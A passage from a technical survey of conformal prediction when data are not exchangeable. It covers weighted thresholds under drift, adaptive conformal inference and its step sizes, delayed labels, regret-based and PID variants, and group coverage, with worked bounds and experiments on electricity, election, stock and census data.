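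2. If the prediction set misses the truth, position K is strange in the swapped list. The test score is now at position K, and the swapped list has finite scores where the method had placed weight at infinity, so its quantile is no higher than the threshold. This step requires the test example to have the largest weight, which is why no weight may exceed 1.
3. For each i, position i is strange in the swapped list with at most the probability that it is strange in the original list, plus d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)). This follows from the definition of total variation distance.
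4. In the original list, the probability that position K is strange equals the expected total weight of the strange positions, which is at most α. Adding the weighted distances gives the bound.

The sequence as a whole can be far from exchangeable. In an example from Barber and colleagues, the answers are coin flips that land heads with probability 0.51 at even steps and 0.49 at odd steps. With enough flips, one can detect the pattern almost with certainty, but the distributions of any two flips differ by at most 0.02 in total variation, so ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage.

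### Distances between scores

The proof uses only the scores, and discarding information cannot increase total variation distance, so the distance between scores is at most the distance between full examples. It is often much less. Suppose the mean of each of 100 independent, normally distributed features shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The distance is 0.04 for one feature and 0.38 for all 100 together. The distance between scores is still zero if the model's errors have the same distribution before and after the shift.

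Dependence between inputs can have a similar effect. Barber and colleagues consider a linear regression whose inputs form a time series and whose errors are independent. Swapping two examples disrupts the series, so the distance between the original and swapped data may not shrink with more data, but the distance between the two lists of regression errors shrinks towards zero.

### A drift of 0.0001 per step

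If the examples are independent, the swap distance is at most twice the distance between example i and the test example, because the swap changes two positions. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per step, so an example from j steps ago is at most 0.0001 · j away. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the average distance is at most about 0.05, so at most about 10 percentage points of coverage are lost. With geometric weights, the loss is at most 2 · 0.0001/(1 − ρ), which is 2 points for ρ = 0.99.

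| Decay factor ρ | Bound on lost coverage | Effective sample size | Weight at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10.0 points | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 8.4 points | 924 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 2.0 points | 199 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 points | 39 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 points | 19 | 10% |

Faster decay improves the bound but leaves less data for setting the threshold. For a 90% target, a decay factor of 0.9 or less always gives an infinite threshold. At 0.99, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for equal weights. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) guarantees a limit on the error from having less data when there is no drift. With 95% confidence, the weighted distribution of scores is within about 15 percentage points of the true one at every threshold when the effective sample size is 199, and within about 7 when it is 1,000.

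A sliding window of 200 examples has the same bound here as ρ = 0.99 and almost the same effective sample size, but the two bounds differ after an abrupt change. If the distribution changed completely k steps ago, the bound for geometric weights is ρᵏ, which takes 230 steps to fall below 10 percentage points at ρ = 0.99. The window's bound is 50 points after 100 steps and zero after 200.

For small α, even a 2-point loss of coverage may be too much. Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound for independent data and training methods that ignore the order of the examples. If each calibration example comes from the test distribution with probability 1 − ε and from any other distribution with probability ε, miscoverage is at most α/(1 − ε). With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this is 1.05%, whereas the additive bound allows about 11%. However, the calibration distribution can be very close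 to the test distribution in total variation without being such a mixture, and then only the additive bound is useful.

### How loose the bound is

Total variation distance can be too pessimistic even when it is measured between scores, because it accounts for all events, not just whether a score falls below a threshold. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, give an extreme example in which the calibration scores are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and the test score is uniform on the same interval. The distance between each calibration score and the test score is 1, because a continuous variable has zero probability of equaling a fixed value, so the bound gives no coverage guarantee. But with 99 calibration scores, the 90% threshold is 0.904, and the actual coverage is 90.4%.

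They instead use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. If the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, the coverage loss is at most this distance, without the factor of 2. For scores that drift, their bound includes a sum of squared distances and is not always tighter. In the example with 1,000 equal weights, their bound would allow a loss of about 27 points instead of 10 if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances were as large as the total variation distances.

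### Training methods that favour recent data

Under drift, it also makes sense to train the model mainly on recent data. Split conformal prediction allows this because the model is trained separately. Full conformal prediction trains on the calibration examples and the test example together, and its usual proof requires a training method that ignores their order, so the proof does not cover training that favors recent examples.

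Barber and colleagues remove this requirement by making the random swap part of the method. Each example has a tag, such as its time or its weight in a regression. Before training, the method draws K as in the proof and swaps the tags of example K and the test example. The coverage bound then holds for any training method.

Shuffling all the tags would remove the dependence on order but make the tags useless for training. Swapping two tags among thousands also removes the dependence, and usually changes the model very little. The swap could still do real damage to a model that relies heavily on the latest observation, a problem Barber and colleagues leave open. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a similar bound for a method in which each example's score may depend on all earlier examples. The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α minus twice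 the average total variation distance.

### Electricity and election data

Barber and colleagues tested full conformal prediction with linear regression in simulations and on the Australian electricity data. The task was to predict the electricity transferred between New South Wales and Victoria from prices and demand in the two states. The dataset had 3,444 half-hourly observations, taken between 9 a.m. and noon over two and a half years. At each step after the first 100, the methods used all earlier data to predict the next value. The researchers also ran the methods on a randomly shuffled copy, which is exchangeable.

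The simulations had 2,000 steps and four inputs, with regression coefficients that either jumped twice or moved steadily. The table gives coverage, with average interval width in brackets, for a 90% target and ρ = 0.99.

| Method | Simulated jumps | Simulated drift | Electricity | Electricity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.9% (0.639) |
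| Weighted threshold | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) | 89.0% (0.606) | 90.8% (0.652) |
| Weighted threshold and regression | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) | 89.3% (0.527) | 90.8% (0.663) |

Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage but made the intervals wider. Weighting the regression as well made them narrower than the unweighted ones, because the model was more accurate. On the shuffled data, where old examples are as useful as new ones, weighting made the intervals slightly wider and more variable. The electricity transfer is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so even the best intervals spanned about half the range.

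The bound is conservative for the simulated drift. The changing coefficients moved the distribution by about 0.0005 per step in total variation, so the bound for ρ = 0.99 allows a loss of about 10 percentage points of coverage. The weighted threshold lost 1.2.

The election experiment used weights based on similarity instead of time. It used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the relative change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in each of the other 1,957 US counties. This split imitates election night, when eastern counties tend to report first. Training counties received less weight the more their 2016 demographics differed from the test county's, at a rate that gave an effective sample size of about 100.

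| Method | Linear regression | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Weighted threshold | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Weighted threshold and regression | 84.0% | 83.5% |

Coverage was still at least 6 points below the 90% target, so counties with similar demographics in the east and the west were evidently not interchangeable. Barber and colleagues report no interval widths for this experiment, so it is hard to judge how much wider the intervals had to be to gain the extra coverage.

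### Fixed weights and density ratios

Correct density-ratio weights restore the full 1 − α guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that estimating them is feasible mainly under covariate shift or label shift. Drift can also change the relation between inputs and answers, and fixed weights require no model of that change.

Fixed weights also do not lower coverage if there is no drift, whereas weights that depend on the inputs can. Weights based on age preserve coverage in this case because the age of an exchangeable example carries no information about its score.

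Fixed weights cannot correct for a difference that all the calibration examples share. If a hospital gives its model to a clinic for the elderly, every calibration example may be at the same distance from the clinic's distribution. The bound for independent data is then at least 1.8 times that distance for any weights that give a finite 90% threshold. Fixed weights are useful only if some of the calibration data resemble the test case and the user has a good idea which ones do.

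### Other losses

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that does not increase as the prediction set grows. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and a larger setting λ gives larger sets. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(λ) + 1) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The 1 in the numerator treats the test example's loss as the worst possible. The expected loss is then at most α plus the weighted sum of distances between Z and Zⁱ.

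Farinhas and colleagues also justify geometric weights. Minimising the weighted sum alone would put all the weight on the test example and make the sets useless, so they add a penalty for uneven weights. The best weights then decrease exponentially with distance. If distance grows in proportion to age, the decay factor is constant.

In a simulated task with ten possible labels per example, the goal was to keep the average share of true labels that the sets missed to at most 20%. Under steady drift, the unweighted method missed 22.5% and the weighted method missed 18.2%. With two abrupt changes, the unweighted method missed 24.6% and the weighted method missed 19.6%.

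In a question-answering experiment, calibration questions closer in meaning to the test question received more weight. The weighted and unweighted methods both kept the average loss at the intended 0.30, but the weighted sets contained 23.0 candidate answers on average instead of 24.6. The theorem for fixed weights does not cover these weights, because they depend on the data. A version of the bound still holds, with distances conditional on the weights.

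### Whether the bound can be computed

The main objection to the guarantee is that users cannot compute the bound. It depends on the distance between each past distribution and the test distribution, and a data stream provides only one observation from each. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) makes this point about the conditional distances needed for data-dependent weights. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation distance without knowing the densities, and uses unlabelled data to quantify the coverage loss in two other ways.

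Past data can show that the distribution has moved, which puts a lower limit on the drift. But an upper limit requires assumptions about changes too subtle to detect and about the step from the last observation to the test case. In the worked example, a drift of 0.001 per step instead of 0.0001 would raise the bound for ρ = 0.99 from 2 to 20 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues reply that choosing good weights requires only qualitative knowledge, such as that recent data are more relevant. This is a good argument for using the method, and the electricity results support it, but it doesn't establish a guaranteed coverage level. They also leave open whether users can tell from the data when coverage is likely to hold. If the true answers arrive after each prediction, as they did for electricity, users can instead measure coverage as they go and adjust the threshold accordingly.

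## Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each true label arrives. It tracks only one number and doesn't require knowing how the data are changing.

### The update

The number is a working level αₜ, which takes the place of α in the calculation of the threshold. It usually starts at α. Each time step t works as follows:

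1. Take the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores as the threshold, often using only recent scores, and form the prediction set as usual.
2. Observe the true answer. Let errₜ be 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where the step size γ is a small positive number.

Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these values, each covered answer raises the level by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. Nine covered answers offset one miss, so the level stays steady only when the sets miss 10% of the time.

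Adaptive conformal inference relies on some quantile of the old scores still giving the intended coverage after the data change, which is usually the case. If scores have risen so much that the old 90% quantile covers only 83% of new answers, the 98% quantile might cover 90%. The worst-case methods fix one cautious quantile in advance, whereas adaptive conformal inference searches for the one that gives the intended coverage on current data. Users can also retrain the model and update the scores at every step.

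### Why long-run coverage holds

Long-run coverage is the fraction of time steps at which the prediction set contained the true answer. The proof requires the convention that the set contains every possible answer when the level is below 0 and none when it is above 1.

The first part of the proof shows that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so it could fall below −γ only from a level that was already negative. But at a negative level the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises. Similarly, when the level is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls.

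The second part adds up the updates. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ · Σ (α − errₛ),

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. After T steps, therefore,

(number of misses) − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / γ.

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, dividing by T gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. This is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

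The bound is much tighter for undercoverage, which is usually the greater concern. The level starts only 0.1 above zero, so the number of excess misses is at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21. Coverage is therefore at least 87.9% after 1,000 steps and between 89.8% and 91.8% after 10,000.

### Frequencies and probabilities

The proof holds for any data sequence, even if an adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the answer. It also holds for any method of constructing the scores, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out, because it uses only the update rule and the record of hits and misses.

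The guarantee is about how often sets contain the truth over the whole sequence, not the probability that the next one will. Suppose an adversary picks an answer outside the set whenever there is one. With γ = 0.005, the level falls below zero after 23 misses. From then on, about nine sets in ten contain every possible answer, and the rest miss. Long-run coverage is 90%, even though every set that excluded any answer missed the true one.

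A less extreme concern is that the level might swing between too high and too low, so that errors in the two directions cancel. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, tested for this on stock-market data by grouping days by their level. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups, whereas cancelling errors would have made it too high on days with a low level and too low on days with a high one. They used a later version of the method that tunes the step size automatically, so the result may not apply to a fixed step size.

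### When the set becomes everything or nothing

Infinite sets also occur without an adversary. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven sets contain every possible answer. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* that infinite intervals are common at larger step sizes. Levels above 1 are rare because α is small.

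Infinite intervals make it harder to compare methods, because the average width is no longer defined. Zaffran and colleagues reported the median width, and also the average after replacing infinite widths with a large finite value. In some of their simulations, a larger step size reduced the median but increased the average, so reporting only the median can hide how often the intervals are too wide to be useful.

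Keeping the level above some minimum, such as 0.01, would avoid infinite sets but lose the guarantee, because the answer could then fall outside the set at every step. The problem is less serious if the answer has known limits. For example, market rules limit electricity prices, so the interval never needs to be wider than the permitted range.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step size makes the method adapt faster. Suppose the data change so that the right level drops from 0.1 to 0.02, as in the example with the 98% quantile. In a simplified model that Gibbs and Candès analyse, the expected coverage shortfall halves about every 150 steps with γ = 0.005 and every 15 steps with γ = 0.05. The level has to fall by 0.08, which takes 16 excess misses with the smaller step size and about 2 with the larger.

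On stable data, a larger step size only adds noise. For exchangeable scores with known quantiles, Zaffran and colleagues prove that the variance of the actual miscoverage is about γα(1 − α)/2. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 for γ = 0.05. This noise also makes intervals wider on average, because lowering the level usually widens an interval more than raising it by the same amount narrows it. For normally distributed errors, their formula gives an increase of about 0.3% for the smaller step size and 2.6% for the larger.

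The coverage bound is a poor guide to choosing γ, because it always tightens as γ increases. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) notes that choosing γ this way leads, in the extreme, to infinite intervals. With γ = 10, for example, the bound is only 1.09/T, but nine in ten prediction sets are either empty or contain every possible value.

Adaptation can also help when the distribution is stable but successive errors are correlated. Zaffran and colleagues simulated a series in which each error had a correlation of 0.99 with the one before, and made 500 predictions with a 90% target. With a fixed level, the intervals covered 72.6% of the answers, even though the calibration scores were regularly updated, because they missed long runs of answers. Adapting the level gave 90% coverage with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05.

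They also predicted French electricity prices for 2019, where intervals with a fixed level covered more than the intended 90% of prices. The calibration data contained price peaks that were rare in 2019, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Adaptive conformal inference with either step size gave the narrowest intervals of any method with adequate coverage.

### What tight long-run coverage costs

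On stable data, even ideal sets with exactly 90% coverage at every step would violate the bound. If misses are independent, their number after T steps has a standard deviation of √(0.09T), which is 30 after 10,000 steps and 300 after a million. With γ = 0.005, adaptive conformal inference never allows more than 21 misses beyond the expected 10%, so its sets must sometimes differ from the ideal ones.

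Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give a lower bound on these departures. They consider methods that keep long-run coverage within a constant times T^(−β) of the intended level for every sequence. For independent data, they count the steps at which exactly one of the two sets, the method's or the ideal one, contains the truth. The expected count grows at least as fast as T^max(1/2, β) in the worst case over score distributions.

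Ordinary split conformal prediction already has a count of order √T, because it estimates the threshold from data. A long-run guarantee therefore makes the count grow at a faster rate only if β is above 1/2. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, so its count grows in proportion to T.

Gui and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. It uses split conformal sets, but returns every answer when another miss would break the limit, and an empty set when another covered answer would. In simulations with 250,000 steps, these exceptions did almost no harm at β = 0.3. The method seems preferable if the data are probably stable and the long-run guarantee is only a safeguard. It is less attractive under drift, because the underlying sets adapt slowly and the method may often return every answer or an empty set. Gui and colleagues leave open how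 to keep the sets informative in that case.

### Slowly changing environments

Gibbs and Candès also prove a result about coverage at a single step under a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved environment moves randomly between states and each state has its own data distribution. They assume that the predictive model and calibration scores are fixed and that the process has run long enough to reach a steady state.

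Let D be the average change, from one step to the next, in the level that would give miscoverage of exactly α. Let L be the fastest rate at which miscoverage can change with the level. The mean squared difference between the actual miscoverage and α is then at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The first term reflects the delay in following the environment, and the second reflects the noise from the updates. Their sum is smallest when γ = √(2D), so the best step size is larger when the environment changes faster.

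With L = 1 and D = 0.0000125, the best step size is 0.005 and the bound is about 0.005. Its square root is 7 percentage points, which is large compared with a 10% target for miscoverage. At the same step size without drift, the square root is still 5 points, whereas Zaffran and colleagues' formula gives 1.5. The bound is looser because the proof replaces (α − errₜ)² with its upper limit of 1, although its average is only α(1 − α) = 0.09.

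Gibbs and Candès (2022) acknowledge that the assumptions are unrealistic. Users do not know D, real data need not follow a hidden Markov model, and keeping the model fixed makes little sense when the data are drifting. The result is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for certifying coverage.

### Stock volatility

In their stock-market experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted each day's volatility, defined as the square of the daily return. They used GARCH, a standard volatility model, and refitted it each day to the last 1,250 trading days. The score was the absolute error divided by the predicted volatility, and the threshold came from the last 1,250 scores. They compared updating the level with γ = 0.005 to keeping it fixed at 0.1, and measured coverage over 500-day windows.

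Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae were chosen from twelve stocks to show the fixed level failing. Coverage at the fixed level moved far from 90% for long periods, not only for Fannie Mae in 2008, even though the model and the scores were up to date. Recalibrating on recent data was therefore not enough. The adaptive method's coverage on the four stocks stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%, and the method also performed well on the other eight.

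However, this measure favours the adaptive method. The equation in the proof applies to any window, so with γ = 0.005, coverage over 500 days can be 4 percentage points too low only if the level falls by 0.1 in that time. Stable coverage over two years is therefore partly due to the update rule and does not show that the level was right on each day.

The adaptive method's coverage swung much further from 90% when Gibbs and Candès used the absolute error as the score, without dividing it by the predicted volatility. Absolute errors grow when markets are volatile, so the right level keeps changing. A larger step size partly solved the problem.

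### Election night

The second dataset came from the 2020 US presidential election. *The Washington Post* had used conformal prediction on election night to predict vote totals by county, and Gibbs and Candès replayed a simplified version with 3,111 counties. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, with a random order within each zone, and started predicting after the first 500. For each new county, they trained a quantile regression on three quarters of the earlier counties and calibrated on the rest.

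With a fixed level, coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped well below 90% when the time zone changed. The adaptive method kept coverage close to 90%, with deviations similar to those independent misses would produce. Fixed weights did worse in Barber and colleagues' election experiment, but the fixed-weight method had no results from the later counties.

The replay assumes that each county's result is known before the next prediction. On a real election night, many predictions are pending at once. Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched labels as open problems.

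### When labels arrive late

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses the case where each answer arrives τ steps after its prediction, with τ = 1 as the ordinary case. Each update uses the level and outcome from τ steps earlier, so the levels form τ separate sequences. With τ = 5, for example, steps 1, 6, 11 and so on form one sequence. The original proof applies to each sequence, so the bound on the total gap is τ times as large. With τ = 10 and γ = 0.005, the bound after 10,000 steps is 18 percentage points instead of 1.8, and the limit on excess misses rises from 21 to 210.

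The hidden Markov result also holds when labels are delayed, with D now measuring the change over τ steps. In simulations with correlated errors, performance depended mainly on the ratio of the delay to the time over which the correlation fades. A ten-step delay does more harm when the correlation fades within a few steps than when it lasts for a hundred. The ratio explained overall performance less well when error size varied over time or the process switched between regimes.

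## Stronger guarantees for online methods

A rule that ignores the data can meet its long-run coverage target exactly. For example, a rule that returns every possible answer on nine steps out of ten and an empty set on the tenth covers the truth 90% of the time on any sequence, but none of its sets is useful. Adaptive conformal inference usually behaves much better, but its long-run guarantee does not distinguish it from this rule. As mentioned in the previous section, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) raised the related concern that errors in opposite directions might cancel, in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*.

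Researchers have responded with requirements that the trivial rule cannot meet, such as low loss over short periods or convergence to the right threshold on stable data. Each involves a tradeoff, usually a looser long-run guarantee or stronger assumptions about the data.

### The quantile loss

Many of these methods use the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a threshold q and a true answer with score s, the loss is

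(1 − α)(s − q) if s > q, and α(q − s) otherwise.

With α = 0.1, a threshold that is 0.2 too low gives a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.02. Raising the threshold slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit on each missed answer and increases it by 0.1 per unit on each covered one. These changes cancel out when the sets miss 10% of answers, so the 90% quantile of the scores has the lowest expected loss.

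Gradient descent moves the threshold against the slope of the latest loss, which is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a covered answer. With step size η, this gives

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α),

which is the adaptive update from the previous section, applied to the threshold instead of the level. As Gibbs and Candès point out, their original update of the level is also gradient descent on a quantile loss. There, the highest level at which the set would still have contained the answer takes the place of the score.

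### Low regret and correct coverage

Regret is a method's total loss minus that of a comparator, often the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Gradient descent has low regret for suitable step sizes, but *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that its coverage guarantee does not follow from low regret.

In a version of their example with a 90% target, the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and a method's thresholds alternate between 0.49 and 0.99. Every prediction set misses, with a loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 per step. The best fixed threshold is 1, which has a loss of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on every other step, or 0.025 on average. The method therefore has negative regret and zero coverage.

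The trivial rule shows that correct coverage does not imply low regret either. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the rule's average loss is 0.09, twice that of a fixed threshold of 0.9, so its regret keeps growing even though its coverage is exact.

Low regret does imply correct coverage if the data are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the method chooses each threshold without seeing the current input. This result does not apply to the example because the example's thresholds move with the scores, which a fixed comparator cannot do.

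Swap regret removes this advantage by comparing the method with the best replacement for each of its thresholds separately. On the steps where the method in the example used a threshold of 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 would have incurred no loss, so the method has high swap regret. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, for smoothly spread scores, low swap regret is essentially equivalent to correct coverage among the steps that used each threshold.

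### Running several step sizes in parallel

Users rarely know how fast the data are changing, so Gibbs and Candès's later method learns which step size to use:

1. Run eight copies of adaptive conformal inference, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128, and give them equal weights.
2. Form the prediction set using the weighted average of their levels.
3. After observing the answer, reduce each copy's weight by a factor that depends exponentially on its quantile loss.
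4. Redistribute a small share of the total weight equally among the copies, so that one that has done badly can recover quickly.
5. Update each copy's level using its own record of hits and misses.

The theorem bounds regret over every interval of n steps, for any data sequence. The comparator may change its level during the interval, so it can track the right level at each moment. If its level changes by V in total, the method's average excess loss is at most of order √(log n / n) + √(V/n). The trivial rule cannot satisfy such a bound for long intervals.

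The constants in the bound are large, however. Gibbs and Candès tuned the method for intervals of 500 steps, and at that length the bound is about 0.24 when there is no shift. The trivial rule's excess loss is only 0.045, and the bound does not fall below that until the interval is about 15,000 steps long. The case for the method at shorter intervals is therefore empirical.

In one simulation, the mean of the data alternated between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, then between the original values again. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues also combines several step sizes but gives old and recent losses similar importance. It was slow to increase its step size in the second phase and never reduced it in the third, while the new method adjusted its step size both times. On the stock data, the new method also worked well with the absolute error as the score, although a fixed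 step size of 0.005 had performed poorly with that score. The new method's coverage over 500-day windows varied about as much as it would if misses were independent with probability 10%.

The method does not guarantee exact long-run coverage. Gibbs and Candès prove exact coverage only for a version in which the weights react less and less to new losses, which would slow its response to later shifts. They recommend against this version unless the rate of change is constant, and found that the bias without it was too small to matter in their examples. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023) describes a related algorithm that starts a new copy at every step and keeps each one active for a limited time.

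### Step sizes that shrink

With a fixed step size, the threshold never settles, even on stable data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, for independent draws and a fixed model, the coverage of individual sets is 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often. This happens because there is eventually a run of hits or misses long enough to push the threshold outside the range of the scores. Such runs may be extremely rare. For example, with scores between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, it takes 23 consecutive misses to raise the threshold from 0 to 1.

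They shrink the step size over time, for example to t^(−0.6) at step t. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the threshold can reach any value, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise vanishes. For independent draws from one distribution, the threshold then converges to the true quantile if that quantile is unique. The model may keep learning as long as its scores also converge.

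Long-run coverage still holds for any sequence. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the gap after T steps is at most

(B + η₁) / (η_T · T).

With B = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.2 percentage points for a fixed step size of 0.05 and 5 points for the shrinking one. The shrinking step size therefore makes the long-run guarantee looser and the method slower to react to late shifts. By step 10,000 the step size has fallen to 0.004, so raising the threshold by 0.2 takes 50 excess misses, compared with 4 for the fixed step size.

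A variant resets the step size after 10 misses or 30 covered answers in a row. When coverage is exactly 90%, a run of 30 covered answers occurs by chance about once every 230 steps, so false alarms are frequent. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on more than 3,000 time series from the varied M4 collection. The table gives averages over these series for a 90% target.

| Method | Long-run coverage | Variance of threshold ÷ variance of scores | Infinite sets |
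|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | 90.2% | 1.58 | 1.1% |
| Shrinking step size | 90.0% | 1.32 | 0.7% |
| Shrinking, with resets | 88.5% | 1.14 | 0.5% |
| Parallel step sizes | 89.5% | 4.11 | 3.7% |

Shrinking the step size gave steadier thresholds and fewer infinite prediction sets, with almost the same coverage. Resets improved both further but lowered coverage. The proof of long-run coverage requires resets to become rare. This reset rule does not ensure that, which may explain the lower coverage.

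### Integral and forecasting terms

A threshold that only reacts to misses lags behind scores that keep rising. If the scores rise by 0.005 per step, the threshold must rise at the same rate, which with η = 0.05 requires 0.05 × (miss rate − 0.1) = 0.005, or a miss rate of 20%. Coverage then stays near 80% until the scores stop rising, which takes at most 200 steps if they lie between 0 and 1.

The method in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds two corrections from control engineering, where PID stands for "proportional, integral, derivative". The new threshold is

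qₜ₊₁ = forecast + η(errₜ − α) + rₜ(excess misses so far).

The middle term, the proportional one, is the ordinary adaptive correction. The forecast comes from a separate model that predicts the quantile of the next score. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) explains that this model is meant to capture trends in the scores, such as the steady rise above. Without such a model, one uses the current threshold qₜ as the forecast.

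The last term is the integral correction, which grows with the number of misses beyond the expected 10% since the start. A common choice is

rₜ(x) = K · tan(x · log t / (C · t)),

where K and C are positive constants, and the value is infinite once the expression in brackets exceeds π/2. With C = 0.1 and t = 1,000, 10 excess misses add 0.8K to the threshold, 20 add 5.2K, and 23 make it infinite.

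A prediction set with an infinite threshold always contains the outcome, so the number of excess misses can pass the limit by at most one, however bad the forecasts are. A similar argument limits overcoverage. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that long-run coverage requires only bounded scores.

The limit grows with time, though, so the guaranteed gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. With C = 0.1, it is still about 1.1 percentage points after a million steps, compared with 0.002 points for adaptive conformal inference, which has a limit of 21 excess misses. PID control can use any forecast, but in exchange its long-run guarantee tightens more slowly.

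The forecasting model is optional. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* omits it because the underlying predictive model can itself learn from incoming data. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines PID control with the weighting of several experts.

### Coverage within groups and at each threshold

Another way to exclude the trivial rule is to require 90% coverage among all the steps that used the same threshold. The trivial rule fails because its coverage is 100% at the threshold that produces full sets and 0% at the one that produces empty sets. Bastani and colleagues developed a method, MVP, that satisfies this requirement even for adversarial data. It also ensures coverage within possibly overlapping groups that the user specifies, such as age bands or regions. Coverage for every combination of group and threshold is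 called multivalid coverage.

MVP gives up fast adaptation. It chooses thresholds from a grid according to their past coverage. Its guarantee applies to the whole sequence, so coverage may be too high in one year and too low in the next. Gibbs and Candès tested a version without groups and found that it adapted little to shifts. On the stock data it often did no better than a fixed level.

Ramalingam and colleagues propose a simpler method for groups alone. Each group has its own parameter, and the threshold for a new case is the sum of the parameters of the groups it belongs to. For a patient in the groups "women" and "over 65", with parameters 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. With η = 0.05, a miss raises both parameters by 0.045, so the threshold for the next such patient is 0.69.

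Each parameter changes only when its group appears, so if it starts at zero, it always equals η times the group's excess misses. A bound on the parameter therefore bounds the group's coverage gap, as in the proof for a single level. Such a bound is hard to prove when groups overlap, because one parameter can grow while another falls and their sum stays the same. The proven bound grows with √T. For 20 groups, η = 1 and 5,283 steps, it allows a gap of about 6 percentage points for a group that includes every step, and it is uninformative for a group with 264 steps.

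The parameters stayed small in experiments, and Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that a much better bound holds when each case is either fully in a group or not in it at all. They tested the method on stock volatility, the airfoil data and census incomes. The census data covered 52,794 people, first from California and then from Pennsylvania, with 12 groups based on race and sex, including one that contained everyone. Group coverage approached the 90% level faster than with MVP, which did not fully converge for some small groups.

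These results warrant some caution because the main comparison used η = 1 with scores between 0 and 1. With that setting, a single miss raises a parameter by 0.9, almost the full range of scores, and the prediction sets could swing between including nearly everything and nearly nothing. The comparison measured how fast coverage converged but did not measure the size of the sets. Unlike MVP, this method does not guarantee coverage at each threshold, so the trivial-rule objection still applies to it.

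### Counting the coverage gap at every step

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use a more direct measure called training-conditional regret. At each step, they take the probability that the set will contain the truth, given the past data, and find its distance from 1 − α. The regret is the expected sum of these distances, so gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. The trivial rule is off by 10 percentage points on nine steps out of ten and by 90 on the tenth, so its average gap is 18 points.

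Their method for a model trained on separate data detects drift and then recalibrates:

1. Divide time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on steps. Use one threshold throughout each round, computed from the scores in the previous round.
2. After each answer, consider every block of consecutive steps that starts within the current round and ends now. Compare the number of covered answers in the block with the expected number, and divide the difference by the square root of the block's length.
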